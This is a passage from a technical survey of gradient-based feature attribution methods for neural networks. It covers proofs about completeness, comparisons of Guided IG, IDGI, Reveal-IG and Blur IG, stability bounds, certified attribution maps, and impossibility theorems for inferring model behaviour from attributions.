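
- F = 0 when d is at most δe^(−L).
- F = 1 + ln(d/δ)/L when d is between δe^(−L) and δ.
- F = 1 when d is at least δ.

F climbs from 0 to 1 at a constant rate in the logarithm of the distance, over L units. Rounding off its two corners makes it smooth without making it steeper on this scale. The proof then takes four steps:

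1. In the middle region, F rises with distance from x at the rate 1/(Ld). Elsewhere it is flat.
2. The step from a root back to x has length d and points straight down this slope. The terms for one root therefore add up to −d · 1/(Ld) = −1/L in the middle region, and to 0 elsewhere.
3. The weights have total mass M, so the size of the total score is at most M/L.
4. Since F(x) = 0, completeness requires the total to be −E[F(X′)]. Its size is at least the probability that X′ lies at distance δ or more from x.

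That probability is therefore at most M/L. We can make L as large as we like, so the probability is zero. This holds for every δ, so the baseline must equal x with probability 1.

A fixed baseline leads to a contradiction. With baseline (0, 0), input (1, 1), δ equal to the distance between them and L = 10, SmoothTaylor's total is at most 0.1 in absolute value for any probability distribution of roots, while the output changes by 1. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't remove the contradiction, because L can always be chosen to exceed the new mass.

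The remaining option, using the input x as its own baseline, doesn't help either. The scores would have to add up to zero for every model, so no flow could appear or disappear anywhere. Every unit of log distance along each ray into x would then need the same weight. There are infinitely many such units before x, so their weight must be zero if the total is finite. All the roots would then be at x, where the step is zero and so is every score.

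### How IG gets round the proof

With roots on the line from baseline to input, SmoothTaylor matches IG only if the root at α has weight 1/(1 − α), and the total mass of these weights is infinite. The mass is 2.3 up to α = 0.9 and 4.6 up to α = 0.99, and each further tenfold reduction in the distance to the input adds another 2.3.

In log distance, the weighting has a mass of 1 per unit. The test function's middle region spans L units, and each unit contributes −1/L, so IG's total is −1, as completeness requires.

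A finite weighting can approximate this by stopping just short of the input. If we cut off the weights at α = 0.99, the scores for g add up to 4.93, the output at (0.99, 0.99). For any one model with bounded slopes, we can make the error as small as we like by moving the cutoff closer to α = 1. So the theorem rules out a finite weighting that is exactly complete for every model, but it allows good approximations for some models. The approximation still has a baseline and a straight path, so it is IG in a different notation, with the end of the path missing.

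### Complete methods that aren't linear

All of this assumes that the weights don't depend on the model. Without that assumption, one can make any scores with a nonzero total complete by rescaling them to the correct sum. For g, this turns SmoothGrad's (4, 3) into (2.86, 2.14) and SmoothTaylor's expected (0, −0.5) into (0, 5). Both results are complete, but neither rescaled method is linear.

Several published methods give up linearity for better reasons. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) blame part of the noise in IG's maps on the straight-line path. They found that gradients along this path were about an order of magnitude larger than the slope in the path's direction. Most of the gradient therefore didn't contribute to the change in output, and this part didn't always cancel along the path.

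Guided IG uses the model's slopes to choose its path. At each step it moves only the features with the smallest absolute slopes among those that have not reached their input values, in practice the lowest 10 per cent. The scores are complete whichever path the method picks, because each score is an integral along a path from baseline to input.

For g, the slopes at (0, 0) are 3 and 0, so x₂ moves first. Its slope stays below that of x₁ throughout, and the scores are (4, 1). Adding 5x₂ to the model changes the slopes at (0, 0) to 3 and 5, so x₁ moves first and the scores become (3, 7). This violates linearity, which requires (4, 1) + (0, 5) = (4, 6).

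Guided IG never moves a feature away from its input value, so its paths are monotone. It satisfies completeness, dummy and NDP, but it is not an average over a fixed set of paths, so the repaired theorem needs linearity. Kapishnikov and colleagues also propose a compromise that forces the path to meet IG's straight-line path at chosen anchor points. One anchor halfway along changes the scores for g from (4, 1) to (3.75, 1.25), and more anchors bring them closer to IG's.

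Other methods keep the straight line but change how they divide the output. In *IDGI*, Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) propose a noise correction for any IG-style method computed as a sum over steps. As Myana and colleagues write it, IDGI divides the change in output over each step among the features in proportion to their squared slopes. The shares add up to 1 at every step, so the scores are complete.

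Squaring the slopes favours steep features even when the model is linear. For 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), the squared slopes are 4 and 1, and IDGI returns (2.4, 0.6) instead of (2, 1). The scores also depend on the units. If we measure x₂ in units half the size, its slope halves and the scores become (2.82, 0.18), although the model and the input are the same.

Entropy-regularised IG, which Myana and colleagues propose, divides each step's output in a softer way. The share of feature i is

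exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

where gᵢ is here the slope in feature i and τ is a temperature. These shares also add up to 1. But an exponential is never zero, so a feature that the model ignores still gets credit, which violates dummy. The table compares the methods at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), using the temperature of 3 that worked well in their experiments.

| Method | 3x₁ + x₂² + x₁x₂ | 2x₁ + x₂ | x₁ |
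|---|---|---|---|
| IG | (3.5, 1.5) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Guided IG | (4, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| IDGI | (4.06, 0.94) | (2.4, 0.6) | (1, 0) |
| Entropy-regularised IG | (4.77, 0.23) | (2.19, 0.81) | (0.58, 0.42) |

Every row has the correct totals of 5, 3 and 1. In the first column, however, the last two methods attribute more than 4 to x₁, which no average over monotone paths can do.

Completeness guarantees little by itself. As the temperature rises, the shares approach equality and the scores for g approach (2.5, 2.5), whatever the slopes are. Myana and colleagues report that their method is about 47 times as stable under small changes to the input as the next-best method. Stability keeps improving or levels off as the temperature rises, while the measures of how well the map identifies the right pixels peak near a temperature of 3. So part of the stability comes from depending less on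 the model's gradients. They acknowledge this trade-off. On the measures that rank pixels by importance, their method leads by only 0.44 per cent on average.

All three model-dependent methods pass the spike test, because their totals always equal the change in output. But the spike can also change their paths or shares, so running them on the spike alone doesn't predict what they do with the full model. They need a second check for linearity, such as adding 5x₂ to the model and seeing whether the scores change by exactly (0, 5). IG passes both checks, SmoothGrad fails only the spike test, and Guided IG fails only the linearity check.

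### How a 2026 survey draws the line

Sarpong and Commey sort attribution methods by the mathematical object each one uses. Their four families are Shapley methods, which use a value for every set of features; path methods, which use line integrals; gradient and backpropagation methods; and perturbation methods, which query the model at altered inputs. IG and Guided IG are in the path family, and SmoothGrad is in the gradient family. Sarpong and Commey note that every path integral with fixed endpoints is complete and that SmoothGrad is not, so their boundary between these two families agrees with the spike test here.

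However, sorting methods by how they work can put methods that return the same scores into different groups. C-LIME, as Han and colleagues call it, fits a linear model to the outputs at noisy copies of the input. It uses no gradients, so it would count as a perturbation method, yet it has the same expected scores as SmoothGrad. The flow condition gives the same result for both because it depends only on the weights that a method gives to the model's slopes, not on how a program computes them.

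Completeness doesn't distinguish the path family in the survey either. Sarpong and Commey say that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation also satisfy it, but place both in the gradient family. The flow condition assumes that scores depend only on the function, so it doesn't apply to these two methods, which lack implementation invariance.

The survey's table of properties also has errors that matter here. It lists Guided IG as linear, which the example with 5x₂ disproves. It lists Guided IG's implementation invariance as conditional because the path depends on the gradient. But two networks that compute the same function have the same input gradients, so Guided IG follows the same path for both, apart from kinks and ties. The table also lists SmoothGrad as linear, which is right for signed slopes. But the survey's own formula averages absolute values, and those scores stay the same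 when the model changes sign, so they are not linear.

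## Paths through levels of noise

SmoothGrad and SmoothTaylor use noise of one fixed size, so they describe the smoothed model, not the original. If a noise method instead shrinks the noise to zero, the average output moves from F_σ(x), the smoothed model's output, to F(x), the original model's output, and this change can be divided among the features.

### Shrinking the noise

Give feature i its own noise variance vᵢ, and let G = E[F(x + ε)] be the average output around x. To divide the change in G, we need the rate at which it responds to each variance. A Gaussian density p spreads out as its variance grows, in the same way that heat spreads along a rod:

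∂p/∂vᵢ = ½ ∂²p/∂εᵢ².

Putting this into the average and integrating by parts twice moves both derivatives from p to F:

∂G/∂vᵢ = ½ E[∂²F/∂xᵢ²(x + ε)].

This is Price's theorem, and Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, prove it in these steps. Now lower all the variances together from σ² to 0. Feature i's score is its share of the resulting change in G:

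Aᵢ = −½ ∫₀^σ² ∂²F_√v/∂xᵢ² dv,

where F_√v is the model smoothed with noise of variance v. By the chain rule, the scores sum to F(x) − F_σ(x).

For the running example g at (1, 1), the second derivative is 0 in x₁ and 2 in x₂ at every noise level. With σ = 0.5, the scores are (0, −0.25). Their sum, −0.25, exactly equals the output, 5, minus its noisy average, 5.25.

The derivation assumes that F has second derivatives, but *A general version of Price's theorem* (2017) extends the rule to functions without them, including ReLU networks. The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian either. *A Stein Identity for q-Gaussians with Bounded Support* (Sklaviadis, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar rule for noise that stays within a fixed distance of its centre. This rule averages the second derivative over a slightly more peaked version of the noise and multiplies the result by a constant.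 The paper applies it to training networks, but bounded noise would also limit how far a noisy pixel could go beyond black or white.

Nobody needs to compute second derivatives to get these scores, because they equal those of Expected Gradients with Gaussian baselines around x. The line from the baseline x + ε to x passes through x + uε, with u falling from 1 to 0, so the expected IG score is

−∫₀¹ E[εᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x + uε)] du.

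Stein's lemma turns the expected value into uσ² times the second derivative of the model smoothed with noise of size uσ. Substituting v = u²σ² gives the formula for Aᵢ. So shrinking a cloud of noise onto the input gives the same attribution as averaging over straight-line paths to the input from every point in the cloud.

Those lines all end at x, so the method does well on the spike test. A spike of radius 0.1 at (1, 1) raises the total by 0.993, close to the required 1.

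### Where SmoothTaylor's factor of two comes from

SmoothTaylor's scores for g are (0, −0.5), twice the complete ones. To compare the two methods, measure the noise by its standard deviation r instead of its variance. The complete score is then

Aᵢ = −∫₀^σ r ∂²F_r/∂xᵢ² dr.

For x₂ in g, the integrand is −2r, which goes from 0 without noise to −1 at r = 0.5, so its integral over this range is −0.25. SmoothTaylor instead multiplies the value at the largest noise level, −1, by the whole range of 0.5, which gives −0.5.

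The factor is 2 only for quadratic models. For the saturating model f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), both methods give 0.2 at the bend, x = 1. There the curvature of the smoothed model grows like 1/r as the noise shrinks, so the integrand is constant and the rectangle has the correct area. At x = 2, small noise doesn't reach the bend, and SmoothTaylor gives 0.027, more than six times the complete score of 0.004.

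One can also make SmoothTaylor complete by combining its scores at all noise levels:

Aᵢ = ∫₀^σ STᵢ(r)/r dr,

where STᵢ(r) is the expected score with noise of size r. This doesn't contradict the proof that no finite weighting of the roots gives complete scores, because the weights 1/r add up to infinity as r approaches 0, as IG's do near the input.

Even with completeness, though, every feature of a linear model scores zero. For the scores to be nonzero, the centre of the noise has to move as well.

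### Reveal-IG

In Reveal-IG, Murphy and Shrestha move the centre and shrink the noise at the same time. The method starts from a broad probability distribution that contains little information about the input and gradually concentrates it around the input. They call the distributions along this path probes.

For images, each colour value of each pixel has an independent Gaussian probe with mean μᵢ and noise size sᵢ. Pixel values are scaled so that ImageNet photographs have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. The path starts at μᵢ = 0 and sᵢ = 1, which is pure noise with roughly the same mean and spread as the photographs. It ends at μᵢ = xᵢ with a little noise left, usually sᵢ = 0.25.

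If G is now the average output under the probe, the score of feature i has two parts:

aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂G/∂μᵢ · dμᵢ/dt + ∂G/∂ℓᵢ · dℓᵢ/dt] dt, with ℓᵢ = ln sᵢ².

The first part comes from the moving mean. Its slope ∂G/∂μᵢ is SmoothGrad's score at the current mean and noise size. The second part comes from the shrinking variance, and by Price's theorem its slope is ½sᵢ² times the smoothed model's second derivative. Summed over all features, the two parts equal the change in average output, so neither can be left out.

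For g, the average output under the probe is 3μ₁ + μ₂² + s₂² + μ₁μ₂. Moving the mean along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the usual IG scores of (3.5, 1.5). Shrinking s₂ from 1 to 0.25 lowers the average output by 1 − 0.0625 = 0.9375. This decrease is attributed entirely to x₂, so the scores become (3.5, 0.5625). Their sum, 4.0625, equals the rise in average output from 1 to 5.0625.

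The variance part also gives credit to pixels that the mean part ignores. A pixel of exactly average colour has μᵢ = 0 throughout, so its mean part is zero, just as IG gives nothing to black pixels with a black baseline. But the variance part can still give the pixel a score as its noise shrinks.

### The same method as an average over paths

To estimate the scores, a program draws standard Gaussian noise ξ, evaluates the gradient at z = μ + sξ, and adds

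∂F/∂xᵢ(z) · (dμᵢ + ξᵢ dsᵢ)

to the score of feature i at each step. The second derivative has disappeared, because differentiating F(μ + sξ) by the noise size only takes an ordinary slope multiplied by ξᵢ.

The bracket is the change in z when ξ stays fixed, so for a given ξ the sum approximates a path method along the curve μ(t) + s(t)ξ, which runs from the noise image ξ to the slightly noisy photograph x + 0.25ξ. Averaging over ξ gives Reveal-IG. The Gaussian version therefore has the same expected scores as an average over trajectories in input space, although Murphy and Shrestha contrast their method with methods that take such averages. If the mean and the noise size both change at constant rates, every curve is a straight line, and Reveal-IG is IG with a random baseline and a noisy input that share the same noise.

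The rates matter when features interact. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), IG gives (0.67, 0.33). Reveal-IG gives (0.29, 0.77) if the noise size falls at a constant rate, and (0.39, 0.67) if its logarithm does. Both pairs sum to 1.06, the change in average output. Users therefore have to choose a noise schedule as well as the two ends of the path.

### Revealing features in a table

Gaussian noise makes less sense for data such as a customer's record, where a feature may take only a few values. The tabular version of Reveal-IG therefore uses only values that occur in the data. For each feature, it gives a candidate value zᵢ the weight

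p(zᵢ) exp(−(zᵢ − xᵢ)²/τᵢ),

where p(zᵢ) is how common the value is and τᵢ is a temperature. At a high temperature, the weights match the data. As the temperature falls, they concentrate on values close to the customer's own. Murphy and Shrestha lower each temperature so that all features lose uncertainty at the same relative rate, from 99 per cent of the original entropy to 5 per cent.

Only the weights change, so the method doesn't require the model's gradients. Differentiating the weights shows that a feature gains credit in proportion to the covariance between the output and how close the sampled value is to the customer's. The credit is positive if the output tends to rise as the two values get closer. The method therefore also works for decision trees, where gradient methods return zero. In the insurance example, if a customer has three past claims and the average is one, the score for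 claims approaches 40 × (3 − 1) = 80 dollars as the probe narrows.

However, the values of different features are drawn independently, so the model may receive combinations that no real customer has. The Shapley value's mixtures of input and baseline have the same problem.

Murphy and Shrestha tested this version with small neural networks on 1,000 held-out examples from each of three datasets, which covered bicycle hire, Californian house prices and wine quality. Its main advantage was stability. On the bicycle data, the largest relative change in its scores under small changes to the input was 2.5, compared with 6.4 for IG, 13.1 for SmoothGrad and 38.4 for Expected Gradients. But KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, was better on all three datasets at predicting which features push the output up or down. It was also faster, taking 1 to 3 milliseconds per explanation on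 the bicycle data, compared with about 1.5 seconds for Reveal-IG.

### Blurring the image instead

An earlier method follows a path through levels of smoothing without any randomness. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, introduced Blur IG, which starts from a heavily blurred version of the image and gradually sharpens it. If L(α) is the image at blur level α, the score of a pixel is

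∫ ∂F/∂L · ∂L/∂α dα,

with α falling from its maximum to 0. The blurred image obeys the same heat equation as Gaussian noise. The difference is in what gets smoothed: Blur IG averages neighbouring pixels of one image, while the noise methods average the model's outputs over neighbouring images.

Blur IG's path consists of ordinary images and ends at the exact photograph. Blur IG is therefore an ordinary path method, and its scores sum to the output at the photograph minus the output at the fully blurred image. Splitting the integral by blur level shows the scale at which the network recognises an object. In one comparison by Xu and colleagues, most of the score for a steel arch bridge came from blur sizes between 6 and 3 pixels, and most of the score for a Maltese dog from sizes below 3.

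The case for blurring is that it only removes detail. Fading a photograph from black can exaggerate its dark spots, and fading it from noise can create new ones. Gaussian blur does neither, and no other symmetric blur that treats all scales alike has this property. Xu and colleagues also tested whether the blurred images are more natural inputs for a network. For 50 images in each of 100 classes, they recorded the last wrong label the network gave on the path to the photograph. With blurring, this label was on average 8.59 steps from the right one in WordNet, a tree of word meanings, compared with 9.17 for IG from a noise baseline.

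They also say that Blur IG has no baseline to choose. However, the user still has to set the maximum blur, which affects the results. Murphy and Shrestha used a maximum of 10 because the public default of 50 did worse on every measure they reported.

### A bump beside the path

Murphy and Shrestha first compared the methods on functions of two features. In one test, they moved a small bump in the function around a circle centred on (0, 0) and recorded the scores at the input (1, 1). The bump was always far from the input, but IG's scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to the input. Reveal-IG's scores also changed, but less.

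The effect on IG can be large. Suppose a Gaussian bump of height 1 and width 0.1 is centred one width to the side of the line, near the line's midpoint. The line crosses the bump's flank, where moving towards the centre raises the output. IG then gives one feature 0.76 and the other −0.76, although the bump changes the output at neither the baseline nor the input. A narrower bump has the same effect if its centre is one of its own widths from the line.

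Reveal-IG averages over many lines, most of which miss the bump. On a path whose noise size falls steadily from 1 to 0.25, the noise size is 0.625 at the halfway point. Smoothing at that level reduces the bump's height from 1 to 0.025.

### Tests on photographs

The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, and two classifiers: ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. It included three kinds of measure, on all of which higher is better:

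- *Insertion minus deletion* restores the highest-ranked pixels to a blurred image and, separately, blurs them out of the original. A good ranking makes the class score rise quickly in the first case and fall quickly in the second. Murphy and Shrestha ranked pixels once by absolute score and once by positive score only.
- *Object overlap* is the share of positive scores that falls on the object. It used 879 images for ResNet-50 and 914 for ViT-B/16.
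- *Sensitivity-n* removes random sets of pixels and correlates the sum of their scores with the change in the class score.

| Classifier and method | Insertion − deletion, absolute | Insertion − deletion, positive | Object overlap | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50: SmoothGrad | 0.165 | 0.020 | 0.567 | −0.001 |
| ResNet-50: IG | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.518 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-50: Expected Gradients | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.505 | 0.014 |
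| ResNet-50: Blur IG | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.566 | 0.003 |
| ResNet-50: Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.596 | 0.080 |
| ViT-B/16: SmoothGrad | 0.326 | 0.053 | 0.528 | −0.006 |
| ViT-B/16: IG | 0.164 | 0.209 | 0.471 | 0.023 |
| ViT-B/16: Expected Gradients | 0.149 | 0.198 | 0.444 | 0.014 |
| ViT-B/16: Blur IG | 0.366 | 0.269 | 0.524 | 0.011 |
| ViT-B/16: Reveal-IG | 0.377 | 0.495 | 0.555 | 0.081 |

Reveal-IG's lead is largest on the two measures that use the signs of the scores. SmoothGrad does much worse on these than on absolute scores, which makes sense because a slope doesn't show whether a pixel's current value raised or lowered the output. Still, Reveal-IG's correlation of 0.08 is weak, since its sums account for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the class score when random pixels are removed.

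Reveal-IG also used more computation in the comparison. It used 50 steps with 10 noisy samples each, or 500 gradients per image, while IG used 50 steps and Expected Gradients used 50 samples. On ResNet-50, an explanation took about 1.1 seconds with Reveal-IG and 0.165 seconds with IG.

Kavak and Wachinger found that extra gradients can make a big difference to their Expected Gaussian IG, which averages IG over baselines of Gaussian noise and is closely related to Reveal-IG. Using 16 noise images instead of one raised the average correlation between summed scores and output changes from 0.07 to 0.21. With 16, the method did better than IG, Expected Gradients and Blur IG on all nine of their measures. With one, it used no more gradients than Blur IG and still beat it on eight. They didn't test Reveal-IG, so it isn't known whether it or Expected Gaussian IG is better with equal computation.

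### What the remaining noise does

Expected Gaussian IG ends at the clean photograph, while Reveal-IG stops with some noise left. Murphy and Shrestha varied this final noise on ResNet-50, and the choice turned out to matter a great deal:

| Final noise size | Insertion − deletion, absolute | Insertion − deletion, positive | Object overlap | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 0.104 | 0.124 | 0.537 | 0.035 |
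| 0.0625 | 0.170 | 0.194 | 0.576 | 0.070 |
| 0.25 | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.596 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.177 | 0.597 | 0.054 |

With almost no final noise, Reveal-IG still does better than IG, but its lead shrinks by 70 to 80 per cent on every measure. In the last row, the noise stays at 1 throughout, so the variance part of the score is zero and the method is IG for the smoothed model. That version beats the one with almost no final noise on all four measures. Most of Reveal-IG's advantage over IG therefore seems to come from explaining a smoothed prediction, and less from the path through noise levels.

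That advantage has a drawback, which Murphy and Shrestha acknowledge. The scores are complete only for the average output, meaning that they sum to the average at the final noise level minus the average at the start. Neither average need equal the output for any particular image. In the two-feature example, a spike of height 1 and radius 0.1 at (1, 1) changes the prediction by 1 but raises Reveal-IG's total by only about 0.025. If a network misclassified a photograph because of an equally fine detail, the scores could miss the cause.

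An adaptive version limits the damage by choosing the final noise size separately for each photograph. It searches for the largest noise size that keeps the average class score at or above 95 per cent of the clean image's score. On ResNet-50, this gave the best object overlap of any setting, 0.609, but slightly lower results than a fixed noise size of 0.25 on the other three measures.

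## What each family can guarantee

Completeness limits how steady an attribution can be. Suppose a complete method explains two inputs, x and y, with the same baseline x′. Its scores sum to F(x) − F(x′) at the first input and F(y) − F(x′) at the second. Subtracting cancels the baseline:

Σᵢ [Aᵢ(x) − Aᵢ(y)] = F(x) − F(y).

So for any complete method, the absolute changes in the attribution scores add up to at least |F(x) − F(y)|. If an invisible change to a photograph cuts the model's score for "gazelle" from 0.9 to 0.1, the pixels' attribution scores must change by at least 0.8 in total. The argument also covers random baselines, as long as both inputs use the same baseline distribution.

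That isn't necessarily a flaw, because if the output falls by 0.8, an account of it should show the fall. But someone who wants to know what the network generally responds to in pictures like this one may prefer a map that ignores such accidental changes, and averaging over noise can produce one.

### A speed limit for noise averages

Suppose the output always lies between −B and B. SmoothGrad's expected map is the gradient of the smoothed model F_σ, so the second derivatives of F_σ determine how fast the map changes. Applying Stein's lemma twice expresses them through outputs alone. In the direction of a unit vector u, the second derivative is

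E[F(x + ε)(Z² − 1)] / σ²,

where Z = u·ε/σ is a standard Gaussian number. Since F is never larger than B in size, this is at most B·E|Z² − 1|/σ², and E|Z² − 1| = 4/√(2πe) ≈ 0.97. The same limit holds in every direction, so

‖SG(x) − SG(y)‖ ≤ (0.97B/σ²) ‖x − y‖.

The limit doesn't depend on the number of features or the steepness of the model. It can't be lowered, because a model that outputs −B within a distance σ of x along u, and B further away, reaches it at x. If the output is a probability, subtracting ½ from it doesn't change the gradient, so we can take B = ½. With σ = 0.5, the limit is 1.94.

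No complete method has such a limit. A model's output can rise from 0 to 1 over any distance r, however short, and the sum of the scores must then change at a rate of 1/r.

Similarly, SmoothTaylor's expected scores never exceed 0.97B in absolute value, and as feature i varies, its expected score changes at a rate of at most 1.51B/σ. All these limits apply to expected scores. An average over finitely many noisy copies can still jump slightly whenever one copy crosses a kink.

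*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) gives a related result for outputs between 0 and 1. It applies Ψ⁻¹, which converts a probability into the matching point on the standard Gaussian curve, to the smoothed output F_σ, and Ψ⁻¹(F_σ) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ. This limits how fast F_σ itself can change, so the length of SmoothGrad's map is at most 0.4/σ. Two maps therefore differ by at most 0.8/σ, and the bound on how fast the map changes adds information only when the input moves by less than about 1.65σ.

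That distance is very short for photographs. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.15, it is about 0.25, whereas brightening every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by one grey level (1/255) moves the image by 1.5. The guarantee therefore covers larger changes to a few pixels but not a faint change to all of them.

### Integrated Gradients can be less steady than its model

Completeness sets a minimum for how much the scores change, but no maximum. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* proves that IG may not be Lipschitz on networks with ReLU or max units, so its scores can change arbitrarily fast as the input changes. The proof uses the function |x₁ − x₂|. Its output is 0.01 at both (1, 1.01) and (1, 0.99), but the IG scores jump between these points because the whole line from the baseline (0, 0) switches to the other side of the kink at x₁ = x₂.

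The cause is IG's path rather than completeness. Shapley values also satisfy completeness, but the same move only changes them from (0, 0.01) to (0.01, 0). If the model's output never changes faster than K, no Shapley score changes faster than 2K, even for ReLU networks, because each score is an average of differences between two outputs.

For smooth models, the same paper proves a limit for IG. Suppose the slope in feature i never exceeds M in size, the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and the feature's allowed range has width w. Then the score of feature i changes at a rate of at most

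M + wL/2.

The first term covers the change in the input's distance from the baseline. The second covers the shift of the line between them. When the input moves, a point a fraction t of the way along the line moves t times as far, so points on the line move half as far as the input on average. For the running example g on the unit square, M is 4 for x₁ and L is 2.41, so the limit on the rate is 5.2. The rate at (1, 1) is 3.5.

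Smoothing turns this into a guarantee for any bounded model, including ReLU networks. For F_σ, M is at most 0.8B/σ and L at most 0.97B/σ², so each score from IG on the smoothed model changes at a rate of at most

0.8B/σ + 0.48wB/σ².

The scores are still complete, but for the smoothed output instead of the real one, which is the kind of compromise that Reveal-IG makes.

### Agreement between retrained networks

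Stability can also mean that retraining a network leaves its maps largely unchanged. Ye and Farnia, whose 2024 work showed that more noise takes a map further from the original gradient, bound how much the expected map can change when one training example is replaced. For SmoothGrad, the bound shrinks as σ grows, though more slowly than the factor of 1/σ given in their introduction.

In one experiment, they trained two ResNet-50 classifiers on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each network's map. They measured overlap as the number of shared pixels divided by the number that appear in either map's top 500. Smoothing with noise of 15 per cent of the pixel range raised the overlap from 0.061 to 0.122 for the plain gradient and from 0.085 to 0.163 for IG. Even after smoothing, the two plain-gradient maps shared only about a fifth of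 their top pixels.

Two newer architectures, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, were an exception. Smoothing lowered the overall visual similarity between their IG maps from 0.268 to 0.242, although the overlap of the top pixels still improved.

### Certified maps

Randomized smoothing is a way to prove that small changes to an input can't alter a result. It takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input and calculates how far the input can move before the vote could change. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) applied the idea to attribution and gave a guarantee on how many of a smoothed map's top K pixels remain in the top K after an input change of limited size.

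Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. Their procedure works with any attribution method:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image many times and compute a map for each copy.
2. In each map, mark the top K per cent of pixels as 1 and the rest as 0.
3. Certify a pixel if it gets the same mark in more than a share τ of the copies, and abstain otherwise.

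The guarantee follows from the result in *Lipschitz Thinking*. A pixel's expected share of 1s is a smoothed output between 0 and 1, so Ψ⁻¹ of that share changes at a rate of at most 1/σ. A share above τ therefore stays above one half for any change to the image shorter than σΨ⁻¹(τ). With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, this radius is 0.10. Anani and colleagues state that the certified mark can't change within the radius, but the argument proves only that 1s remain the majority. The share could fall from 75 to just over 50 per cent, and the procedure would then abstain.

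Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 photographs and 100 noisy copies of each. When the methods scored the input pixels directly, IG and the plain gradient had almost no certified pixels. The best results came from layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the output. The researchers blame IG's result on its multiplication by the input, but that can't be the full explanation, because the plain gradient also did poorly without it.

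A certificate doesn't show that a map is informative. In the last spatial layer of the convolutional networks, the plain gradient produced nearly constant, grid-like patterns, so most pixels had certificates. But these maps located the right photograph no better than chance in a test with four photographs in a grid.

The radius is also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.10 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image alters each value by about a fifteenth of one grey level. Raising τ increases the radius but requires more copies. At τ = 0.95, no method had any certified pixels, and none could have had any with only 100 copies. If the true share were 95 per cent, all 100 copies would still agree 0.6 per cent of the time, which is above the permitted error rate of 0.1 per cent.

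The certified map contains only marks, so its entries don't add up to an output. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (Wang and Kong, 2024) keeps the sizes of the scores. It averages the map over points drawn uniformly from a ball around the input. When the input moves, only the parts of the old and new balls that don't overlap can change the average. If no map has length greater than M, the change in the average has length at most A, which is M times the volume lying in exactly one of the two balls, divided by the volume of one ball.

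They conclude that the cosine of the angle between the two average maps, which is 1 when they point the same way, is at least ‖h‖/√(‖h‖² + A²), where h is the original average. This bound is slightly too high. Suppose a fifth of each ball lies outside the other. Let the map be (0, 1) in the overlap, (−1, 0) in the rest of the first ball and (1, 0) in the rest of the second. The averages are (−0.2, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.88, but the formula gives a minimum of 0.90. The formula treats a change at right angles to h as the worst case, but a change that also points partly against h can turn the average further. The correct minimum is √(1 − A²/‖h‖²), provided A is smaller than ‖h‖.

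Their attack experiments don't depend on this formula. For a normally trained network, the rank correlation between IG maps before and after an attack was 0.17 without smoothing and 0.38 with it. Networks trained to resist such attacks had correlations between 0.50 and 0.78 without smoothing, and adding smoothing lowered them slightly.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, object that guarantees based on a smoothed classifier don't apply to the original one, and that heavy smoothing reduces accuracy. They instead use random trials to estimate how often a prediction stays the same when a few more features are added to those the explanation selected. In one of their examples, adding three patches changes the prediction from "loggerhead sea turtle" to "coral reef". For any model, about 150 trials are enough to get within 10 percentage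 points of the true rate with 90 per cent confidence. This guarantee applies to the selection of features, not to the steadiness of the scores.

### What can a user infer from a complete attribution?

People often use complete scores to answer questions about nearby inputs, such as whether a higher income would help a loan application. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that without further assumptions about the model, the scores are not a reliable way to answer such questions.

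Inferring a model's behavior from an attribution can be treated as a hypothesis test. One hypothesis might be that the output rises with income near the applicant's current income, and the other that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and decides whether to reject the first hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping it, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, each for the worst possible model. Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects with probability 0.3 has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, and the two add up to 1 whatever rejection probability they choose.

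The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary within a neighbourhood of the input, and the baseline has some chance of lying outside that neighbourhood.
- The possible models include every function that behaves in a chosen way inside the neighbourhood and is piecewise linear, with two pieces, outside it.

ReLU networks of moderate size can satisfy the second assumption if the behaviour inside the neighbourhood is also piecewise linear. Under these assumptions, for any complete and linear method,

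specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

So no way of reading the scores beats guessing in the worst case. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature must get the score it would get from its own function. Linearity, dummy and completeness, as defined earlier, together guarantee this.

An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Take the input x = 1 and the baseline 0, and compare the models

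F₁(x) = x and F₂(x) = min(11x/9, 2 − x).

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 in both. But as x goes from 0.9 to 1.1, the first model's output rises and the second's falls. In general, one can choose any behaviour near the input and still get any score by changing the model elsewhere.

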